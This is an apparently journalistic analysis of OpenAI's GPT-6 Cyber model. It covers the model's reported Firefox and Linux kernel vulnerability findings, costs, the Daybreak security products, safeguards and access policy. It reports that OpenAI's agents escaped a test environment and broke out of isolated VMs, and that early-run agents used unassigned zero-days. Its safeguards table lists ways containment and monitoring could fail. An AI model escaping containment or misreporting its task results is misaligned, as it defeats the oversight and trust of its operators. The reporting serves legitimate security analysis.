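OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* says Mozilla gives that rating to flaws that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. ETV Bharat reports that the model also found 30 known issues to be more severe than previously thought. OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed patches.

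Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer at Mozilla, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that the model had found unknown high-severity flaws even after several generations of AI models had helped to harden the browser. He added that it had identified improvements to Firefox's architecture and "helped us ship fixes to millions of users". He did not say how many flaws the model had found.

ITPro reports in *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* that Mozilla has patched all 81 flaws. The German site Hardwareluxx reports in *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* that just over 60 have been fixed, which fits better with Help Net Security's report that Mozilla had released fixes for "many" of them.

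GPT-6 Cyber's 81 flaws outnumber the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. In early 2026, a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found 14 such flaws, almost a fifth of the 2025 total. But a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped Mozilla fix 180 in a single release, Firefox 150. GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox after the easier flaws had presumably been fixed, though some of its 81 may be in code that Mozilla has written since.

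OpenAI has not said how many reports it sent Mozilla to arrive at 81 high-severity flaws. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic had earlier submitted 112 reports, of which 22 led to CVE numbers and about 90 did not concern security. At Anthropic's rate of high-severity flaws per report, OpenAI would have needed about 650 reports. OpenAI's rate was probably much better, because a reproducible test eliminates many mistakes.

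Improving a program's architecture could be more valuable than fixing individual flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a recurring method of escaping Firefox's sandbox, which Mozilla had blocked with a single design change. When Mozilla staff later read the logs of an AI model's search for flaws, they saw that it had tried this method many times and failed.

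### What the Linux numbers count

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the day before GPT-6 Cyber's release, describes a search of the Linux kernel by "our cyber model", which OpenAI confirmed the next day was GPT-6 Cyber. The search concentrated on local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain root access, or full control of it. For example, a thief who stole a receptionist's login to the dental clinics' server should be able to see only what the receptionist can see, but with such a flaw the thief could read and change everything on the machine.

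OpenAI ran the search in mid-October on the latest kernel. Groups of AI agents worked in stages, and each stage used the results of the one before.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2,308 | Possible flaws that agents reported after reading part of the code |
| 1,724 | Reports that agents confirmed by triggering the flaw in an isolated virtual machine |
| 1,169 | Working exploits that gave an ordinary user root access |
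| 948 | Distinct flaws behind the 1,169 exploits |
| 588 | Flaws among the 948 that were previously unknown |
| 304 | Critical findings that OpenAI had reported to maintainers, with proposed patches, by the model's release |

The agents read only about 7% of the kernel, or 2.8 million lines, chosen because they matter for security and ordinary users can reach them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) adds that the exploits worked on a standard desktop system with its usual protections on.

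The 1,724 reproduced flaws probably include duplicates. OpenAI counted exploits of the same flaw as one, which reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948. If duplicates were equally common among the 1,724, the agents reproduced about 1,400 distinct flaws. Hardwareluxx misreads the 1,169 as additional cases, and ITPro's figure of 1,726 is evidently an error.

OpenAI says that its agents generated patches for all 948 flaws, but that does not mean Linux includes them. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, blurs this distinction. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, goes further and says that the owners of the software have patched everything. That can't be right for Linux, because OpenAI was still sending reports to maintainers.

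The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports 588 previously unknown flaws but doesn't explain the figure. When OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis, maintainers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and 299 more were under public discussion, which leaves 588. If OpenAI calculated the figure this way, "previously unknown" means that nobody had publicly reported the flaw by late October, though an attacker could still have known about it.

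### Errors and human checks

The agents failed to reproduce 584 of their 2,308 candidates. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls all 584 false positives, which would be about a quarter of the total. But according to TechRadar, only 3% of the 584, or about 18, came from incorrect analysis by the model. An agent can fail to trigger a real flaw that requires particular hardware or rare timing, so the number of false positives could be anywhere from about 18 to 584.

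In an early run, agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits used a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 still gave root access, but a patch for the assigned flaw would not have stopped them. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

Security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sends a report. If they reviewed all 948 flaws within the ten days, they averaged about 95 a day, which would leave little time for each patch in code as complex as the kernel's.

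OpenAI also credits the agents with at least ten exploitation techniques that its researchers had not seen before. The company showed them to outside specialists in kernel exploits, who didn't know them either. The techniques came from a sample of 166 exploits, the same number that the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced in a July run of the same system. The match may be a coincidence, but if the sample was that July set, at least some of the credit belongs to Sol.

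### What the $1.2 million paid for

The full figure, $1,213,430, covers the model's use over the whole run at the prices OpenAI charges customers. According to Punto Informatico, the model carried out all four automated stages: finding flaws, reproducing them, building exploits and writing patches. The sum therefore also covers 291 demonstrations, not counted among the 948, of flaws that leak information.

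The price covers only model use, not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its findings or the time of the Linux maintainers who received the reports. OpenAI's cost of running the model may also differ from the price it charges.

| $1,213,430 divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|
| 1,724 reproduced findings | $704 |
| 948 distinct flaws with a root exploit | $1,280 |
| 588 previously unknown flaws | $2,064 |
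| 304 critical findings reported with patches | $3,992 |

OpenAI uses the second row. The third row is more useful for judging what the search added to public knowledge, but it is still an underestimate because it leaves out labour.

OpenAI also compared its costs with the prizes in two hacking competitions, which have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux root exploit. At those rates, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. Competitions pay that much because such exploits are scarce, and no organiser would buy 948 at the full rate, yet Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* treats the upper figure as what OpenAI would have had to pay people for the same work.

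OpenAI's smaller trial on an adapted version of kernelCTF offers a better comparison. In kernelCTF, Google pays researchers to break into a hardened version of Linux that exposes less code to attack. GPT-6 Cyber's pipeline produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, which was about a fifth more per exploit than on the standard system. The real programme had accepted 26 such zero-day exploits over many months of 2026. However, Google had not accepted the pipeline's 21 exploits, and the programme's participants may also have used AI.

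### Better than what came before?

In June, The Hacker News reported that OpenAI's security programme had produced 24 root exploits for Linux, which OpenAI has since attributed to GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*, published by the Colombian technology site Enter.co, Sol's 166 exploits in July cost $513,690, or about $3,100 each. GPT-6 Cyber found more than five times as many as Sol, at less than half the cost per exploit.

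OpenAI says that both models used the same system, so this is the closest the field results come to a controlled comparison. But OpenAI spent more than twice as much on the October run, Sol may have refused some exploit work, and the kernel changed between the runs. A run with GPT-6 Astra on the same code and with the same budget would show what the specialised training added.

No one has done such a run with human researchers or conventional tools. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which make it crash, and people have used it on the kernel for years. But unless someone runs it on the same 2.8 million lines with the same $1.2 million budget, we can't tell how many of the 948 flaws it would have found.

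### Brotli, OpenAI's own systems and a mock power plant

In one of two smaller cases, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models to write exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, an open-source data compression tool whose code is included in many applications. The exploits showed that an attacker could run code remotely in affected applications. Help Net Security credits the models with developing and validating the exploits, but does not say which model or person first found the flaw.

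OpenAI also used the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own infrastructure, including the systems on which it trains its models. It had good reason to do so, since its agents had escaped a test environment in the summer. Agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several vulnerabilities to escape isolated virtual machines and run code on the computers hosting them. The company patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported problems to outside suppliers. Only OpenAI has reported these results, and it has not said how often the agents succeeded or which models contributed most.

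The Dragos trial used real engineering software in a mock power plant. The model found two zero-days in the software, which exposed the protective relays' settings and the logic that triggers the circuit breakers. Someone with that information could plan an attack on a substation more precisely, though being able to read the settings does not mean being able to change them. Rob T. Lee of Dragos did not name the software, so outsiders cannot ask its maker to confirm the flaws.

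### From real flaws to prevented harm

These results cover some of what the benchmarks leave out. In Linux, unlike in ExploitGym, the agents also had to find the flaws, decide which ones mattered and propose patches. The code was in use, and nobody had arranged it to suit a test. Fixes also have to satisfy maintainers, who know the program and have no stake in OpenAI's scores.

Other people had reported or fixed 360 of the 948 Linux flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, if its figure of 588 previously unknown flaws excludes those cases. This 38% overlap is strong evidence that at least those flaws were real. It is also a reason for urgency, because if other researchers can find more than a third of the same flaws, attackers with capable models probably can too.

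None of this measures how much harm the fixes prevented. A fix stops an attack only if somebody would have found and used the flaw before it disappeared for other reasons, and nobody knows how many of the Firefox or Linux flaws that applies to. An attacker needs only one flaw to get in, so fixing 300 of 948 equivalent flaws may not slow them down much.

### Patching is the bottleneck

The number of known flaws was already rising fast before GPT-6 Cyber's release. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). Reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, according to daily.dev's summary. OpenAI's 304 critical findings equal the number of reports the list would receive from others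 in about two years at the earlier rate, or in one or two months at the newer rate.

Maintainers used to complain about incorrect reports. Mozilla tried earlier models on Firefox and gave up because of the false positives. That has changed at least for Linux, where most of the new reports were correct, according to Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted on DEV Community. But a correct report takes more of a maintainer's time than a bad one, because somebody has to write or check a patch, test it and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

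OpenAI has tried to ease this load on maintainers. At the Linux community's suggestion, it sent the most serious findings first, and it attaches a proposed patch to its reports. The remaining findings will go through Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits work with more than 30 open-source projects. The firm expects a "firehose" of bug reports to reach maintainers who are already "spread thin", so its engineers validate findings and work on patches with the projects. OpenAI reported early on that the engineers had identified hundreds of security issues but merged only dozens of patches, and that many findings still awaited disclosure.

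On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". He was writing four days after OpenAI's post, when many of its findings had yet to reach the maintainers, so new reports could easily have outpaced fixes again.

Most organisations get Linux from a distributor. After the main kernel is patched, the distributor has to adapt the patch to its own version and release an update, which each customer then installs. Red Hat, one of these distributors, has complained that the people who found Copy Fail, an earlier kernel flaw, told the kernel's developers but not the distributors. In another case, a leak forced a researcher to publish the details before anyone could develop patches.

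Delay in patching matters more once a flaw is public. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may soon be able to write exploits for such flaws. It already advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched system effectively has root access. At the dental clinics, a receptionist's stolen login could expose the whole server until someone installs the update, even if GPT-6 Cyber found the flaw quickly.

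## The deployment product and the rules of access

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel left maintainers with hundreds of patches to check. Any company that uses a strong model to search its own code will face the same problem on a smaller scale. The product that Forlini described in September was meant to help. She expected it to automate work, help patch vulnerabilities and give OpenAI more oversight, and she called it a first for the company.

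On 12 November OpenAI presented two products. Daybreak Red Team, which is in early access, uses a group of agents to look for possible attacks on a web application and confirm which ones work. Daybreak Defense Factory, which is in preview, investigates reported flaws and prepares fixes. Daybreak Red, despite the similar name, is the access tier for cyber models.

### Are these the products Fortune's sources meant?

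This is probably true, but no source confirms it. When Fortune covered the release of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, Shao referred to the magazine's September report about the model but did not mention a product.

| Forlini's description | Daybreak Red Team | Daybreak Defense Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Automates work | Agents test an application together | Scans run on a schedule or when code changes |
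| Helps patch vulnerabilities | Tests whether a patch stops the exploit | Writes a proposed patch |
| Helps customers deploy GPT-6 Cyber | Model not named | Model not named |
| Gives OpenAI more oversight | Possibly, through its review of what agents can reach | Possibly, because scans run in OpenAI's cloud |

The products fit the first two rows well but not the third, because Forlini's sources described a way to use one particular model.

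The fourth row depends on where the agent runs. A customer who uses a model through the API, the interface that connects the model to other software, can run the agent on its own machines. OpenAI then receives the requests and sends the replies, but may not see everything else the agent does. OpenAI's current product page, *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, says Defense Factory's scans and patching all run remotely, which should let OpenAI see more of the agent's activity. OpenAI doesn't present this as a purpose of the product. It also offers a plugin that runs scans on the customer's own computer and stores the findings there.

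### One finding, from scan to retest

Suppose the company that makes the dental clinics' booking software has never noticed its missing check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* describes what the two products would do with such a flaw. *The defender’s window is closing*, which OpenAI had published by 3 September, explains a similar process in more detail for OpenAI's own systems. The version customers get may differ in places.

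One of the company's programmers installs the Defense Factory plugin in ChatGPT and connects it to GitHub, where the company keeps its code. She can scan the whole main version of the code or only the folders that handle bookings. An agent finds server code that looks up each booking by its number without checking whose it is. This may not be a flaw, because another part of the program might make the check.

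To find out, an agent starts a copy of the booking website in an environment isolated from the live system and fills it with invented patients. It logs in as one of them and asks for another's booking. If the server sends the booking, the flaw is real. In OpenAI's design, a vulnerability counts as validated only with evidence of this kind, however suspicious the code looks. If the copy won't start because its database is missing, the agents record the result as inconclusive and keep it with the finding. Red Team can also validate flaws this way, including those that an outside researcher or another company's scanner has reported.

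The agents then check whether anyone has already reported the flaw and work out who should fix it. Assigning a fix is quick in a small firm, but OpenAI had to map its systems first, and in the beginning its staff still had to find the right team for each problem themselves.

An agent now writes the missing check and tests it on the copy. The exploit should fail, and a patient should still be able to open her own booking.

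An engineer reviews and tests the patch before adding it to the main version. She can ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about the evidence, or tell it something it couldn't learn from the code. For example, receptionists may be allowed to open any patient's booking, which the new check would prevent. An agent that tested the patch only with invented patients would miss this.

Finally, Red Team can run the exploit again to see whether the patch blocks it. The result matters most for the version that patients use. When OpenAI followed up on its own fixes, it found that some patches approved by engineers had not reached all of its servers. In the September design, an organisation would have had to build a custom integration itself to check the live version.

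### OpenAI's results on its own systems

OpenAI developed the process during a security drive in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 areas of its services. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company has published several figures:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | 37% of findings repeated another |
| Validation | Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software |
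| Errors after validation | 0.81% false positives |
| Finding the right team | Teams accepted 90.6% of assignments |
| Fixing | OpenAI reversed 0.53% of fixes |

Some findings may have been duplicates, and OpenAI had trouble telling a nonexistent flaw from a test that had not run properly, so the 19.5% does not mean that four findings in five were wrong. Even so, a team without the validation step would have had a long list of findings and little idea where to start.

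The false-positive rate is impressively low, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it established which of the remaining findings were genuine. It also doesn't say how many flaws the agents missed. The 0.53% reversal rate is about one fix in 190. Engineers usually reverse a fix because it broke something, so the rate is little evidence of whether the other fixes removed the flaws.

OpenAI obtained these results with a large staff and on code it knew well. The booking company would not have that staff, and it probably would not have a ready-made way to start clean copies of its website. OpenAI found that setting up such copies was a bottleneck, and began with a few services that it could run repeatedly. Its agents' severity ratings also varied with the wording of their instructions until staff standardised and tested it.

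### Which models run the products

Help Net Security does not name a model for either product. In September, OpenAI listed the general-purpose models Sol, Terra and Luna for its own Defense Factory, along with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. If the customer products use the Daybreak Red label to reach the tier's current cyber model, they will switch to GPT-6 Cyber when OpenAI points the label to it.

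GPT-6 Cyber would be most useful in Red Team, where an agent has to attack something and a general-purpose model might refuse. It would be less useful in Defense Factory, because Sol and Astra already completed every finding and patching task in OpenAI's tests under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI might therefore run the two products on different models, but this is a guess.

### Was it a first?

For most of a year, OpenAI had been offering tools that find and fix vulnerabilities. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* (2025) reported in December that Aardvark, an OpenAI agent that scanned code for weaknesses and suggested patches, was in private beta.

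Codex Security, a service for the same kind of work, followed as a research preview in March 2026. By late June it had processed more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 repositories, according to SecurityWeek. Human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes, and another 500,000 findings had been "resolved automatically", which could mean anything from a successful patch to a closed ticket. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) describes OpenAI's demonstration at Daybreak's launch in May, in which Codex Security scanned a program, validated the riskiest findings and fixed them. A plugin released in June could also trace attack paths and export its results to a company's other security tools.

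Defense Factory looks like a continuation of this work, and most of it may be Codex Security under a new name. OpenAI illustrates the product page with a picture of Codex Security Cloud, the service featured at DevDay, whose name OpenAI had already used in June for the research preview. An OpenAI guide for organisations building their own Defense Factory directs them to Codex Security's instructions for fixing a flaw and checking the fix.

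Red Team is more plausibly new than Defense Factory because it offers penetration testing as a product, while the earlier tools mainly examined code and wrote patches. The link between the two products is also new, since Red Team can pass a confirmed flaw to Defense Factory and later test the repair.

Forlini's comparison with ChatGPT suggests she may have meant a product built specifically around the cyber models, which OpenAI may never have had before. In that narrower sense, her claim would be correct if GPT-6 Cyber runs Red Team, but as a statement about automated patching it is wrong.

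### Safeguards and the risks they address

A cyber model that refuses little needs protection from thieves, dishonest customers and its own mistakes. OpenAI has separate measures for each.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments | An agent damages live systems or reaches the internet | The agent finds a way out |
| Guardian review | An agent contacts an application outside its authorised scope | The customer described the scope wrongly |
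| Identity checks and legal undertakings | A criminal applies for access | An approved user turns dishonest |
| Hardware security keys | A thief steals a password | The thief takes over a computer that is already logged in |
| Approved network addresses | A thief uses a stolen API credential from elsewhere | The thief is inside the customer's network |
| Monitoring for unauthorised actions | An honest customer's agent goes too far | The monitor reacts too late |
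| Blocking high-risk requests | A user seeks help to damage essential services | The filter also stops legitimate tests |
| Private Safety Processing | A user spreads an attack over many harmless-looking requests | The system mistakes a test for an attack |

Customers should be most cautious about relying on isolation. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer, and GPT-6 Cyber later helped the company deliberately break out of isolated virtual machines. A customer shouldn't assume that an ordinary isolated environment will contain a model good at finding ways out. OpenAI recommends adding a review of the agent's actions and human oversight for risky work.

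In Red Team, this review is called Guardian. Help Net Security reports that Guardian helps control which applications and addresses the agents can reach, but doesn't say whether a model, fixed rules or a person does the reviewing. Fixed rules would be predictable but could produce wrong decisions on an unusual network. A model could take context into account, but another agent's messages might lead it to make an exception.

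International Business Times Australia reports that the rule on network addresses applies by default, so customers can presumably have it changed. A tester who works from hotels and clients' offices would have good reason to ask for an exception. If she got one, someone who stole her credential could also use it from a hotel, unless another safeguard prevented it.

OpenAI's monitoring also compares what the model does with what the user has authorised. This helps only if the authorisation is accurate. If the booking company forgets that its hosting firm owns the servers, the monitoring might allow an attack on them. According to The Vanguard USA, the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. How long each check delays the work is not public.

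None of these measures fully replaces trained refusals, which work even when OpenAI knows nothing about the user. Most of the new safeguards depend on correct information about who the customer is, where the request comes from or what the owner has permitted.

### Watching for misuse without keeping the data

Penetration tests produce information that a company wants to keep secret, including working exploits for its own systems. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days, and these can include the customer's requests and the model's replies. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention instead, under which OpenAI doesn't keep this content after processing a request.

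This makes misuse harder to detect. A user might ask which software a website runs and, a day later, ask for help with a flaw in that software. Either request could come from an honest tester, but the same pair repeated for 50 unrelated clinics looks like preparation for a series of thefts. The automated checks that OpenAI previously used with Zero Data Retention evaluated each interaction separately and could miss the pattern.

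OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, introduced Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

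The same method could reveal an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop, which is hard to recognise from a single request.

The arrangement's weakness is how it handles false alarms. An authorised test can look just like an attack, and OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether to restrict the customer without reading the customer's requests. The customer can appeal and choose to share the relevant records, but if the alert concerned an unpatched flaw, those records might contain the information the arrangement was supposed to keep private.

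OpenAI's guide to data controls in the API now covers the system and sets some limits on the August promise. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It can then keep the content encrypted on its own infrastructure and exclude it from human review unless the law requires it. It can also keep content that its filters have flagged, and let staff read it, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's service for running agents through the API isn't eligible for Zero Data Retention.

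Help Net Security lists Private Safety Processing among the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber, so a hospital or bank may be able to use the model without giving up its agreement. It would have to provide the storage, meet further technical requirements and accept that OpenAI could change the terms. Customers can still opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak use, according to The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop.

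### Who can use GPT-6 Cyber, and at what price

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, it gave no date for extending access to the rest of the tier. At release, access depended on the kind of customer:

| User | Available access |
|---|---|
| Selected Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber through the API and Codex |
| Other Daybreak Red customers | Earlier cyber models until OpenAI extends access |
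| Daybreak Blue customers | General-purpose models, with early testing of Astra for a growing number |
| Clients of security companies in the partner programme | Services built on Daybreak, depending on the provider |
| Open-source projects in Patch the Planet | Help from engineers who use OpenAI's models, and some tools and credits |
| Everyone else | No cyber model |

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, access to Red's models through the API needs separate approval. Most small companies are more likely to encounter the technology through a supplier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that Cisco, Okta and other security firms are working with OpenAI on product integrations and managed services. In its partner announcement, OpenAI tells organisations that want Daybreak's capabilities to contact their security provider or OpenAI's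 sales team. Going through a provider would suit the dental clinics, which have nobody who could judge whether an exploit is real. But the provider would decide what to test, and the clinics might not know which model it had used.

C5N reports prices for GPT-6 Cyber of $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. At those prices, a job in which agents read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $300. The model can take in up to 1.05 million tokens at once, so filling that space once would cost $21. Agents on a long task may read the same code repeatedly, which makes the cost of a complete scan hard to predict from the token prices. OpenAI doesn't list prices for Defense Factory on its product page.

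### The $1 billion subsidy

OpenAI announced on 3 September that it would commit $1 billion to help organisations that protect essential services, including through training, technical support, partnerships and cheaper access. On its Daybreak page, however, OpenAI describes the whole sum as subsidised access over six months and, in a banner, as "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Credits can be spent only on OpenAI's own products and probably cost the company less than their face value.

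State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers can register their interest. Registration does not guarantee support.

If OpenAI values the credits at its normal prices, $1 billion would pay for more than 800 searches like the one it ran on the Linux kernel. For comparison, Shao cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the world would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026. A small water utility might gain more from one engineer who could install the patches than from another thousand findings, so the share spent on training and support could matter as much as the total.

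The subsidy also lasts only six months. A town council that starts using the scans will need to keep scanning as its software changes, so when the subsidy ends it will have to pay or stop. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the council paying, since it regards security as an important way to increase its sales to organisations, though that doesn't make the subsidised scans less useful while they last.

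It is also unclear how much of the subsidy applies to GPT-6 Cyber. The September announcement mentions subsidised "cyber models and products", but at the time the discount for government bodies applied only to Daybreak Blue.

### Do the restrictions hold defenders back?

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the researchers have to work with a model that may refuse their requests.

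The complaint is justified for some kinds of work. Astra under Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's August refusal test. A researcher who wants to show that two small flaws add up to a serious one would probably get little help. An attacker with a modified open-weight model wouldn't be refused, though the model might be too weak to finish the task.

The complaint is much less convincing for everyday defence, because Blue's models completed all of that work in OpenAI's tests. Goller, the Illumio architect, told Infosecurity Magazine that Blue fixed the gap that had affected Hugging Face's staff. He also argued that a model's guardrails have never controlled a company's defence.

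Defenders can also download open-weight models, as Hugging Face did during its breach, so the restrictions don't have to leave them with worse tools than attackers if they have the computers and staff to run such a model. But the restrictions deny them the advantage of a stronger model. OpenAI's argument for Daybreak depends on that advantage, which the company expects to be temporary, so honest researchers waiting for approval lose some of the time they have to use it.

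OpenAI responds that as models improve, "we are also seeing more attempts to use them to cause harm". It gives no number, so outsiders can't judge how much of the increase comes from serious attackers. The company proposes to widen access in stages, first to the rest of Daybreak Red, while more organisations and individual researchers test Astra through Blue. A gradual release lets it find faults in its safeguards while few people have the model. It can also withdraw a customer's access, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

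O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts this reasoning but worries about who is left out. Large companies can afford the approval process and check their own systems first. The volunteers who maintain the open-source code in those systems have no comparable budget, and they receive the reports that other people's AI tools produce. O'Shei also thinks that screening customers helps less than making software harder to attack, because equivalent models will eventually be widely available.

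Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits, addresses part of this. OpenAI's Daybreak page lists 65 open-source projects, 1,885 issues and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is about two thirds of the patches, a good record for code written by outsiders. But the accepted patches equal only about a quarter of the issues, and 65 projects are a tiny part of the open-source software in use. Participating projects get ChatGPT Pro, credits and, under some conditions, Codex Security. Most of their maintainers would still depend on someone else to run the cyber model for them.

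O'Shei overstates one point in saying that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit. The skills overlap, but a programmer can spot the missing check on the booking page and add it without writing an exploit. An attack on a well-protected program, by contrast, may need several flaws that work together. OpenAI can therefore help many people find and patch flaws while restricting the most dangerous exploit work, and this is roughly where it draws the line between Blue and Red. The researchers' complaint is strongest near this line, where a defender has found a flaw but can't prove how serious it is.

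### Anthropic's Glasswing and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI's main competitors also restrict their strongest security tools. Anthropic started Project Glasswing a few weeks before OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. CyberScoop reports that Glasswing is built around Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic says can find vulnerabilities at scale without human guidance. Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Engadget reports that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and patch 271 Firefox vulnerabilities in one release.

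The two companies initially differed more on data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to avoid this. Anthropic then moved to relax the rule for companies that keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers, an arrangement fairly close to OpenAI's.

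Google's Fairwind programme is more relevant to the complaint about Blue. Shao reports that it offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, without cyber guardrails. A researcher whom Blue refuses could apply there, but she would again have to pass a company's checks before starting.
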